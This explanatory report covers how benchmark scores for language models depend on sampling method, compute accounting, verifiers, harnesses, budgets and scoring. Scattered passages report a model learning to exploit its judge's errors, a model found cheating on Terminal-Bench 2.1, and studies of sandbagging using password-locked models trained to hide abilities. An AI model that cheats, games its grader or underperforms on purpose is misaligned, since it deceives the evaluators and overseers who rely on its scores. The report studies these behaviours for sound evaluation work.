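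Labiad and colleagues also tested whether the small model needed the larger one. They trained another copy of the 7B model to answer the problems directly, using the same training problems and judge. It reached 24.7% in 128 attempts, well below the pair's 39.2%, and they conclude that the benefit comes from steering a stronger solver. But with one attempt (pass@1), it scored 16.3%, over seven times the pair's 2.18%.

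To test whether the trained writer's skill carried over to another solver, they gave its ideas to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from a different family. They kept the problems that Qwen had failed and did not filter them again for Llama.

| Source of the ideas for Llama-3.3-70B | DeepMath pass@1 | DeepMath pass@128 | Omni-MATH 2 pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 6.17% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
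| Llama itself | 6.15% | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 5.66% | 31.3% | 12.6% |
| Trained Qwen 7B | 6.83% | 34.3% | 14.0% |

Llama's own ideas raised its score by 2.7 points on DeepMath and lowered it by 0.6 on Omni-MATH 2. Labiad and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this experiment. Their intervals for Qwen on DeepMath extended about three points either way, so if Llama's were similar, neither change would be clearly different from zero. Ideas from the trained 7B model gave a more convincing gain of 8.1 points on DeepMath, but only 1.5 on Omni-MATH 2.

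Even ideas from the untrained 7B model, a tenth of Llama's size, helped Llama more on DeepMath than Llama's own ideas did. Handa and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-3B also did better on HumanEval with Llama's ideas than with its own. A second model may suggest approaches that the solver tends to neglect, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

Qwen 32B gained 14.8 points from its own ideas on the same DeepMath problems, far more than Llama did. Llama may write less useful ideas, or its direct solutions may already cover more approaches. The filter could also account for part of the gap, because it selected problems that Qwen's direct sampling, but not necessarily Llama's, had failed to solve. A test on problems that Llama had failed would help separate these explanations.

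### Older models and a judge that also wrote the answers

All of these experiments used mathematics problems and models released in 2024. None of the solvers was a reasoning model, and each response was limited to 4,096 tokens, so the gains may not carry over to current systems.

They may not carry over to other tasks either. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* tested a different way of adding variety: showing the model its earlier attempts before it makes another. This consistently improved coverage when the task was to find evidence but consistently reduced it when the task was to repair code.

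Grading is another source of uncertainty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the answers in the main experiment, including its own, because a separate judge of similar quality would have required more computing power. It had the correct answer each time, so it only had to check whether the solver's answer matched. But over 128 attempts per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted one incorrect answer in a thousand, independently each time, would credit the solver with about 12% of the problems it never solved.

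Such mistakes would raise every method's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. A method that produces a wider range of wrong answers gives the judge more chances to accept one. Training could make this worse, because the same judge supplied the rewards and a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. The test on Llama does not remove the concern, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded those answers too. Labiad and colleagues report no comparison with a second judge and leave making the evaluation robust to the choice of judge for future work.

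## What an equal-compute comparison requires

Wang and colleagues compared methods at 200 programs per problem, and Labiad and colleagues did so at 128 solutions. Equal numbers of attempts do not guarantee equal compute, because one method can use much more compute per attempt than another.

### Attempts, tokens, operations, money and time

PlanSearch generates observations, a solution in words, a criticism and pseudocode before each program. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1,428 generated tokens per program, compared with 244 for direct sampling. Its 200 programs therefore use about 285,600 tokens, enough to sample roughly 1,170 programs directly.

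Which method scores higher can depend on whether the comparison equalizes attempts or tokens. With five attempts each, PlanSearch is ahead of direct sampling on LiveCodeBench. But five PlanSearch programs use about 7,100 tokens, enough for 29 direct attempts. When Wang and colleagues plotted scores against tokens, PlanSearch overtook direct sampling only at about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for seven PlanSearch programs or 41 direct ones.

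The main PlanSearch results have no comparison at equal token counts. The direct scores for the four main models stop at 200 attempts, or about 48,800 tokens, roughly a sixth of what PlanSearch used. Pass@k often rises about in line with the logarithm of k, so the missing scores can be roughly extrapolated. If that trend continued to 1,170 direct attempts, which would use about as many tokens as PlanSearch, PlanSearch's lead on LiveCodeBench would be 6 to 16 points, compared with 12 to 21 at equal attempts. The lead would be larger if the direct scores leveled off before then. The token counts are averages over three benchmarks, so the ratio on LiveCodeBench alone may differ.

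IdeaSearch, which accounted for at least half of PlanSearch's gain, might do even better on this measure because it generates only one description before each program. However, Wang and colleagues do not report its token count.

In the method of Labiad and colleagues, by contrast, one list of ideas serves all 128 solutions. They estimate its cost in arithmetic operations, using the standard rule that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The idea writer has 7.6 billion parameters and processes about 1,080 tokens per list. The solver has 32.5 billion and processes about 1,060 per solution. One list therefore costs

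(7.6 × 1,080) / (32.5 × 1,060) ≈ 0.24

of a solution, which they put at under 0.3% of the budget for 128 solutions. If the 32B solver wrote a list of the same length itself, the list would cost about as much as one extra solution, or roughly 1% of the budget.

| Cost relative to direct sampling | PlanSearch | One list of ideas for 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Equal | Equal |
| Generated tokens | 5.9 times as many | About 1% more |
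| Operations | About 5.9 times as many, ignoring input | Under 0.3% more with the 7B idea writer |
| Model calls that must run in sequence | Five or six instead of one | Two instead of one |

The figures for Labiad and colleagues' method are calculated as if solutions were about as long with an idea as without one. They also leave out the roughly 13 million solutions used in training, around 100 times as many as one method used on the 1,000 test problems. Labiad and colleagues point out that training happens only once, so the training compute per problem becomes small if the writer is later used on many more problems. That compute is still very large per problem when the writer is used for a single benchmark.

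Counting operations also changes the comparison between the 7B model trained to answer directly, which scored 24.7% in 128 attempts, and the trained idea writer with its 32B solver, which scored 39.2%. Each token from the 7B model takes less than a quarter as many operations as one from the solver, so the 7B model could make about 550 attempts with the same number of operations. Its score rose by only 8.4 points between the first attempt and the 128th, so the extra attempts would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

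A count of generated tokens leaves out the text a model has to read. *Sample More, Reflect Less* calculated the amount of this input for Best-of-N, in which a model writes eight solutions and then chooses one. Because the model rereads all eight before choosing, it read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for repeated sampling. Counting input tokens increased Best-of-N's deficit against repeated sampling from 14.1 to 16.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500. PlanSearch also sends the problem and the observations back to the model at several stages, and the figure of 1,428 tokens doesn't include this input.

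Methods can also be compared by price or by elapsed time, and the two can give different results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* argues, without measuring it, that a ranking by price would stay close to a ranking by generated tokens, because output makes up most of the bill. Elapsed time favors direct attempts, since with enough hardware 200 can run at once and take little longer than one, while methods that work in stages have to wait for each stage to finish.

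### Matching a method at its own cost

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) gave every method the same cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. The baseline, a majority vote over repeated samples, matched or beat both multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model argue with one another, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its answer and tries again. Methods under the same cap can still use different amounts of compute. Debate used 18 queries, Reflexion up to 19 and the baseline 20, and the queries may differ in length.

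*Sample More, Reflect Less* matched compute more closely. It drew 16 direct solutions per question and repeatedly took smaller groups from this pool to find the majority-vote accuracy for one to 16 samples. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. It then measured how many tokens each rival method used and read the baseline's accuracy at that token count from the curve. An evaluator can do the same for idea-first sampling with a single large pool of direct solutions, using pass@k instead of majority-vote accuracy.

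Measuring the compute a method actually uses also shows when the method hasn't run as intended. Reflexion tries again only if the model labels its own answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled all its answers correct, so Reflexion made only one attempt per problem and scored about the same as a single attempt. GuidedSampling nearly failed in the same way in the re-test, where the Qwen models averaged little more than one idea per problem.

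### Estimating pass@k when solutions share ideas

The usual formula for pass@k assumes independent draws, but the programs from one PlanSearch run are not independent. Solutions written from a list of ideas also fall into groups, one for each idea, with different success rates. The formula can therefore give the wrong pass@k for a method that splits its attempts equally among the ideas.

Suppose an evaluator draws five solutions for each of two ideas. Four of the solutions for the first idea are correct, and none for the second are. A user with two attempts would try each idea once and succeed 80% of the time. The usual formula gives 1 − C(6, 2)/C(10, 2) = 66.7%, because it also counts pairs in which both solutions follow the same idea, including the bad one.

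Labiad and colleagues give an estimator that respects the groups. If there are M ideas with b solutions each, S_j of the solutions for idea j are correct, and each idea would get n = k/M attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − ∏ⱼ [C(b − S_j, n) / C(b, n)].

Each factor estimates the chance that all n attempts with one idea fail, and the product estimates the chance that every idea fails. In the example, this stratified estimator puts the chance of at least one success at 1 − (1/5)(5/5) = 80%.

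They used the ordinary formula anyway to keep the comparison with direct sampling simple, and showed that on average it can only understate the idea-first score under an even split. The two estimators agree when k equals the number of solutions drawn, so the pass@128 results are unaffected. The pass@50 results on MATH came from 100 solutions and may be slightly low. If one idea works 5% of the time and nine never work, the shortfall would be about 0.2 points.

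Pooling solutions from several lists of ideas can cause the opposite error. In the theory section's example, where only approach B works and the model picks it a tenth of the time, a run with ten independently drawn ideas succeeds 49.0% of the time. Suppose an evaluator pooled solutions from many such runs and picked 100 at random. Those solutions would come from far more than ten ideas, so the formula would give about 63.4%, which overstates a single run's chance of success.

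A safer approach is to repeat the whole procedure, including generating the ideas, and count the share of runs that produce at least one correct solution. This estimate is unbiased no matter how strongly the solutions within a run depend on one another. It takes more compute because each run gives only one success or failure per problem.

Small test sets also make comparisons imprecise. With 150 questions, the 95% intervals in *Sample More, Reflect Less* extended between 2.6 and 6.3 points either way. In ten of its 36 comparisons, a method did significantly worse than repeated sampling after a correction for multiple tests within each combination of model and benchmark. Only two remained significant after a correction across all 36. A gain of two or three points in the best of many model-prompt pairs is therefore weak evidence.

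### Problems chosen because the baseline failed

Labiad and colleagues built their main test set from problems that the 32B solver had failed 128 times in a row, but the solver may still be able to solve them. If it had a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 128 times in a row 53% of the time, and would then have a 47% chance of solving the problem in another 128 attempts.

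Labiad and colleagues pooled their ten fresh batches of direct solutions and estimated that a new set of 128 would solve 19.5% of these problems. Direct sampling also solved some of the MATH problems that each solver had failed 100 times in a row.

An evaluator who used the original zero as the baseline would credit any new method with this recovery. The best trained ideas would appear to add 39.2 points on DeepMath instead of 20.2, and the ten generic hints 22.6 instead of 3.6. Even rerunning the same model with the same prompt would appear to add 19 points. Labiad and colleagues avoided this by comparing every method with fresh direct samples.

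The problems may also be hard for only one model. The 7B model trained to answer directly solved 16.3% of them on a single attempt, while the 32B solver solved 0.23%. The limited number of samples behind the filter, which is Labiad and colleagues' explanation, cannot explain so large a difference, since the 32B solver's fresh attempts still nearly always failed. The 7B model may have learned methods that the larger one lacks, or learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

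### A large gain on a small subset

The effect of a method on a whole benchmark is a weighted average:

change overall = (share in the subset × change there) + (share outside × change there).

The earlier estimate of 0.2 points for the 32B solver's own ideas assumed that the MATH test set has 5,000 problems. Labiad and colleagues do not state the size, but their results are consistent with it. The 32B solver failed 178 problems 100 times in a row, which is 3.6% of 5,000, and it left 3.8% of MATH500 unsolved at pass@50. The table extends the estimate to all five solvers. It shows the largest gain from any of the five writers' ideas, first on the problems each solver failed and then on the full set, assuming no change on the other problems.

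| Solver | Failed problems | Share of the test set | Best gain on them, in points | Gain on the full set, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 493 | 9.9% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 274 | 5.5% | 5.2 | 0.28 |
| 7B | 185 | 3.7% | 9.7 | 0.36 |
| 14B | 176 | 3.5% | 7.4 | 0.26 |
| 32B | 178 | 3.6% | 8.8 | 0.31 |

A loss of a third of a point on the other 4,822 problems would cancel the 32B solver's gain. Such a loss is plausible, since GuidedSampling's original procedure lost about one point on MATH500.

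The DeepMath result shrinks in the same way. The test set came from a group of about 11,800 problems that the solver got right less than 5% of the time. The whole collection has roughly 103,000 problems, so a 20.2-point gain across that group would raise the overall score by about 2.3 points.

Someone choosing a method for everyday use needs its effect on all problems. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve problems it has so far failed needs the effect on those problems, even if they make up only a few percent of the benchmark.

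### What a user gets without the answer key

Pass@k measured with a known answer or a perfect set of tests is an upper bound on the success rate a user would get by choosing one of the same k solutions.

The bound can be very loose. With the best trained ideas, the 32B solver produced at least one correct solution for 39.2% of the DeepMath problems, but only 2.18% of its solutions across all the problems were correct, which is also the chance that a user who picked one at random would be right. On the problems it solved, an average of about seven of the 128 solutions were correct. Seven correct solutions would win a majority vote only if each wrong answer appeared fewer times.

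Asking a model to choose among its own solutions doesn't reliably help. *Sample More, Reflect Less* gave each Qwen2.5 model eight of its own solutions and compared its choice with a majority vote over the same eight. On the two benchmarks, the majority vote was 8.0 and 11.3 points better for the 1.5B model, and 5.3 and 17.3 points better for the 3B model. For the 7B model it was 2.0 and 1.3 points better, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gap was smaller for the 7B model mainly because its choice matched the majority more often. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the majority was usually right. The study tested no model above 7B, so larger models may choose better.

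Software tests are more dependable than a model's opinion, but they can also pass incorrect programs. The main study of repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It had models keep writing programs until one passed the original tests in HumanEval or MBPP, then checked that program against the much larger sets of tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program that passed the first set but failed the second was a false positive.

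More attempts cannot remove false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the tests. A model submits the first program that passes, so the chance that a passing program is correct limits its final accuracy. Weaker models produced false positives at a higher rate. Some had a limit below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any number of attempts.

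The proportion of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt at a problem is independent of the last. This happens because a model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, and it mostly writes wrong programs for the problems that remain.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy problems make up 58% of the set. Llama solves them on 87% of attempts and the hard ones on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results when Llama submits the first program that passes.

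| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | No program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

An evaluator using the same imperfect tests would record a pass@10 of 99.4%, though only 71.4% of the problems end with a correct program. Going from two attempts to ten raises the share of problems that end with a correct program by 7.0 percentage points and the share that end with a wrong one by 10.8. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts is best here, even ignoring the compute used.

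In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, it was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero. The proportion of false positives rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, so those models could benefit from many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

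Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were weak. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. The study used only models from 2024 or earlier and did not try methods that make the sampled programs more varied. Idea-first sampling could reduce the effect by finding correct programs sooner, or increase it by producing more kinds of wrong programs that weak tests miss.

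Evaluators can detect false positives only if they score solutions with stricter tests than the ones they used to select them. The public-test filter used with PlanSearch meets this condition because evaluators score the selected solutions on hidden tests.

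## Observed differences when one model is tested under different set-ups

Idea-first sampling changes what a model reads before it writes a solution. Evaluators also choose the prompt, the harness, the budget of tokens or money, which attempts count, and how to score them, and these choices can change a score at least as much. Most of the cases below vary one or more of them without isolating the effect of ideas or plans. These cases show how much one model's published score can depend on the set-up, but not whether listing ideas first would have helped.

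### Prompts and harnesses on coding tasks

Small changes to a prompt now seem to matter little on simple question-and-answer tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, compares four popular software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, each of which words the question differently. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. With only 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points.

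Switching harness made a larger difference, moving scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. In Epoch's chart, as described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the two models' scores with three harnesses range from roughly 55% to 72%. The benchmark has 500 problems, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps of this size. But each harness has its own prompts, tools and sampling settings, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

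*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports smaller differences in scores but very large ones in reported cost. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, in which an agent works through a command line. They used the same task instructions and nearly the same system prompts throughout.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
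|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap is 8 points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. The paper's separate breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks in four of the six combinations, which would make the largest gap 10 points. This result is consistent with Epoch's, because 50 tasks are too few to rule out an effect of 11 or 15 points.

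The 40-fold difference in tokens may be partly due to how the harnesses count them. With Qwen, Goose's total averages about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, while OpenCode used about 26,000 per turn. An agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and 750 tokens would cover little of it, so Goose's reported total may omit input that the other harnesses count. Vats and Golev acknowledge that accounting may contribute to the difference, but argue that the ratio is sound because Goose does report totals.

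*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger test, also found that harnesses had little effect on average scores. It ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. That 0.3% could still mean a standard deviation of up to about 2.7 percentage points among the harnesses' average scores, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25 and √(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027. The harness's effect on token use depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three.

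Commercial harnesses don't always beat simple ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, compares models by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code beat METR's default harness in 50.7% of bootstrap samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

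A harness can also lower a score if it stops the model too soon. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B on writing missing methods for Django, a web framework. The model scored 66.6 without a harness, 39.6 in one limited to ten steps, and 63.5 in one limited to 75. A 7B version's score instead rose from 5.9 without the harness to 24.5 with ten steps.

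### What the model remembers on ARC-AGI-3

The widest gap between harnesses for a current model is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

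| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is smallest at max and largest at low. The adapter also cost less at every level (about $17,000 to $23,000 per run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000), so its higher scores did not come from spending more.

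OpenAI had tested the same features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing older history instead of dropping it raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

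OpenAI was testing its own model and gives no separate score for each setting. The retained reasoning presumably included plans, but it also included everything else the model had worked out about the game, so the gain is better evidence about memory than about generating ideas.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both results with labels. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to test a model with the memory features its developer designed. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

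Other models may reach the same ceiling with a suitable harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose published score is 30.16%. The claim comes from the harness's own vendor. If it holds up, near-perfect scores from custom harnesses can no longer be used to rank these two models.

### Token budgets in agent tests

Agents often run until they solve the task or reach a limit, so a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with Irregular, a security company, by giving models much larger token budgets than usual on computer-security tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number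 of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the test to other fields. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In the earlier study, AISI cautions that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

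The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than METR's. For the best recent models on security tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI describes 2.5 million tokens as relatively low, but says the cap keeps horizons measurable and comparable between models. Its longer estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is especially uncertain.

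The same token limit can restrict one model much more than another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, of two anonymized models tested on Cybench, a set of security challenges, Model E hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed and Model F on 19%. Model F usually ended its failed attempts long before the limit, so raising the limit alone would probably not help it much.

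Extra spending also helps less after an agent has made a decisive mistake. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, which tests attacking skills, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching logs, they often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

Evaluators can estimate scores at several budgets from one set of long runs by counting a success at each smaller budget only if the agent reached it within that budget. This avoids separate runs for each budget, but an agent that knew about the smaller budget might have worked differently. The estimate therefore measures how much the score drops when runs are cut short, and it may understate the best a model could do on a tight budget.

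### FrontierMath Erdős: two, five or seventeen problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, all unresolved when Epoch AI assembled it in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and that four other models resolved none.

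Even the fixed budget needed a correction, because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices and the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that ran to the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture (problem 1) during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The display Astra saw overstated its remaining budget, and it may have paced its work accordingly, which the correction can't undo.

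Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the original test would probably not have produced them. Astra also failed at least once on each of the three, so a single attempt with a larger budget might have missed them too. The rise from two solved problems to five reflects both a larger budget and counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Changes to the agent may also have contributed, although its extra features made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test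 on other open conjectures.

The additional attempts don't count toward Astra's score, which remains 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that they did not follow the fixed protocol and that Epoch tried some problems more often than others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The stated cost of the benchmark run is about $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at the intended $300 each. At Astra's actual prices, the failed attempts in that run alone cost at least $35,000.

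Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 problems as resolved by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not measure Astra's performance. Epoch keeps outside solutions separate from its own runs.

Combining successes from different models and runs can raise a total without any change to the harness or the budget per attempt. On the original FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted every problem that any model had solved in any run. The total was 57%, which no single model had reached. Results from 32 runs of GPT-5 suggested that its own total would level off below 50% however many times it was run.

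### Writing a design document first

The case closest to idea-first sampling comes from *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026), an uncontrolled report by one software developer. In the developer's harness, a supervising agent asks a second agent to write a design document, turn it into a plan, and carry out the plan. With GPT-5.5, this harness solved 89.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published 83.8% for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

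Most of the gain disappeared when the developer reran plain Codex, which scored 88.8%. The new harness did better on some tasks and worse on others, and finished ahead by one task out of 89. An evaluator who relied on the published baseline would have reported a gain of six points instead of one. The developer had also started with tasks that plain Codex failed, which can favor a new method, as the filtered problem sets in the idea-first experiments can.

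The harness became less effective after a switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developer found the model hard to steer away from its own reasoning. Further changes brought the score to 94%, but jumploops then discovered that the model had begun to cheat. The score can't be used as evidence about design documents until any tasks the model passed by cheating are excluded.

### Scoring and technical failures

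Some large differences are unrelated to how well a model works on a problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, with the benchmark's output limit of five tokens. The service hosting the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests with an error message. The scoring software searched those messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit at 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

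The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. The best scored around 80% and the worst below 40%, according to The Decoder's account of Epoch's chart. Some providers rejected requests or cut responses short, and Epoch counted errors that persisted after retries as failures in this test. One provider did not receive the requested reasoning effort for gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

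A stricter standard for success can change a score even when the solutions stay the same. METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge existing solutions that models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests.

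### What uncontrolled comparisons cannot show

A model can also get similar scores in two set-ups while solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in its web app and 13% in Epoch's harness, but 17% across the two runs combined. Each set-up was run only once, so the difference could be due to the set-ups or to chance.

Several of the other comparisons also changed more than one thing.

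| Case | Difference in score | Main change | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond | 74% to 80%, not significant | Prompt | Temperature |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 and 15 points | Harness | Prompts, tools and sampling settings |
| Two models on Terminal-Bench Pro | 0 to 8 points | Harness | Limits on turns |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% to 99.9% | Harness | Reasoning effort |
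| AISI's security tasks | About 8% more tasks solved | Budget | Nothing, if the same runs supply both scores |
| Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 2 to 5 problems | Budget and selection | Versions of the agent |
| GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% to 17% | Selection | Web app or harness |
| GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% to 89.9% | Prompt and harness | Extra model calls |
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | 0.3% to 81.4% | Scoring of error messages | Output limit |

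When two features change together, an evaluator can't tell how much each contributed to the total gain. To separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction on ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator would need to run the same model with neither feature, with each one alone, and with both. Comparisons across publications are weaker still. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, warns that published results for a model on SWE-bench Verified may come from different versions of that model, with different reasoning settings and numbers of retries.

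A higher score also isn't enough to determine whether the model already had the ability or the harness supplied part of it. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code and built maze solvers and other tools for each game. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A fair test of design documents would change only the document and keep the supervising agent, the number of calls and the token budget fixed. One version could use a document written for a different task, like the shuffled ideas in Labiad and colleagues' experiment. If the score stayed the same, the extra calls or the harness would explain the gain, not the design.

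## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the highest score that the best possible set-up would produce. If a new prompt raises a score from 40% to 50%, the best set-up might also have reached only 50%, or it might have reached 80%. If the score doesn't change, the prompt may have failed to elicit a hidden capability, or the model may not have one. Researchers get around this by training models to hide an ability unless a switch is used. They can then measure how much of the ability an elicitation method recovers without the switch.

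Without a switch, even a model with a clear motive to underperform is hard to assess. *Propensities Please* (2026) tells a model that it will lose some of its abilities if it answers more than 10 of 20 questions correctly. A low score alone can't show that the model held back because, as the paper notes, underperformance is relative to a capability that may be unknown.

### Password-locked models

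In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a strong model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The resulting model performs well only for someone who knows the password. In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters learned to write programs like those of Pythia-1B, which has one billion, when prompted without the password.

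Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For a test of translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. By this definition, a list of ideas the model wrote itself is a reasonable prompt, but ideas from a trained helper, like those that brought Labiad and colleagues' solver to 39.2%, may not be.

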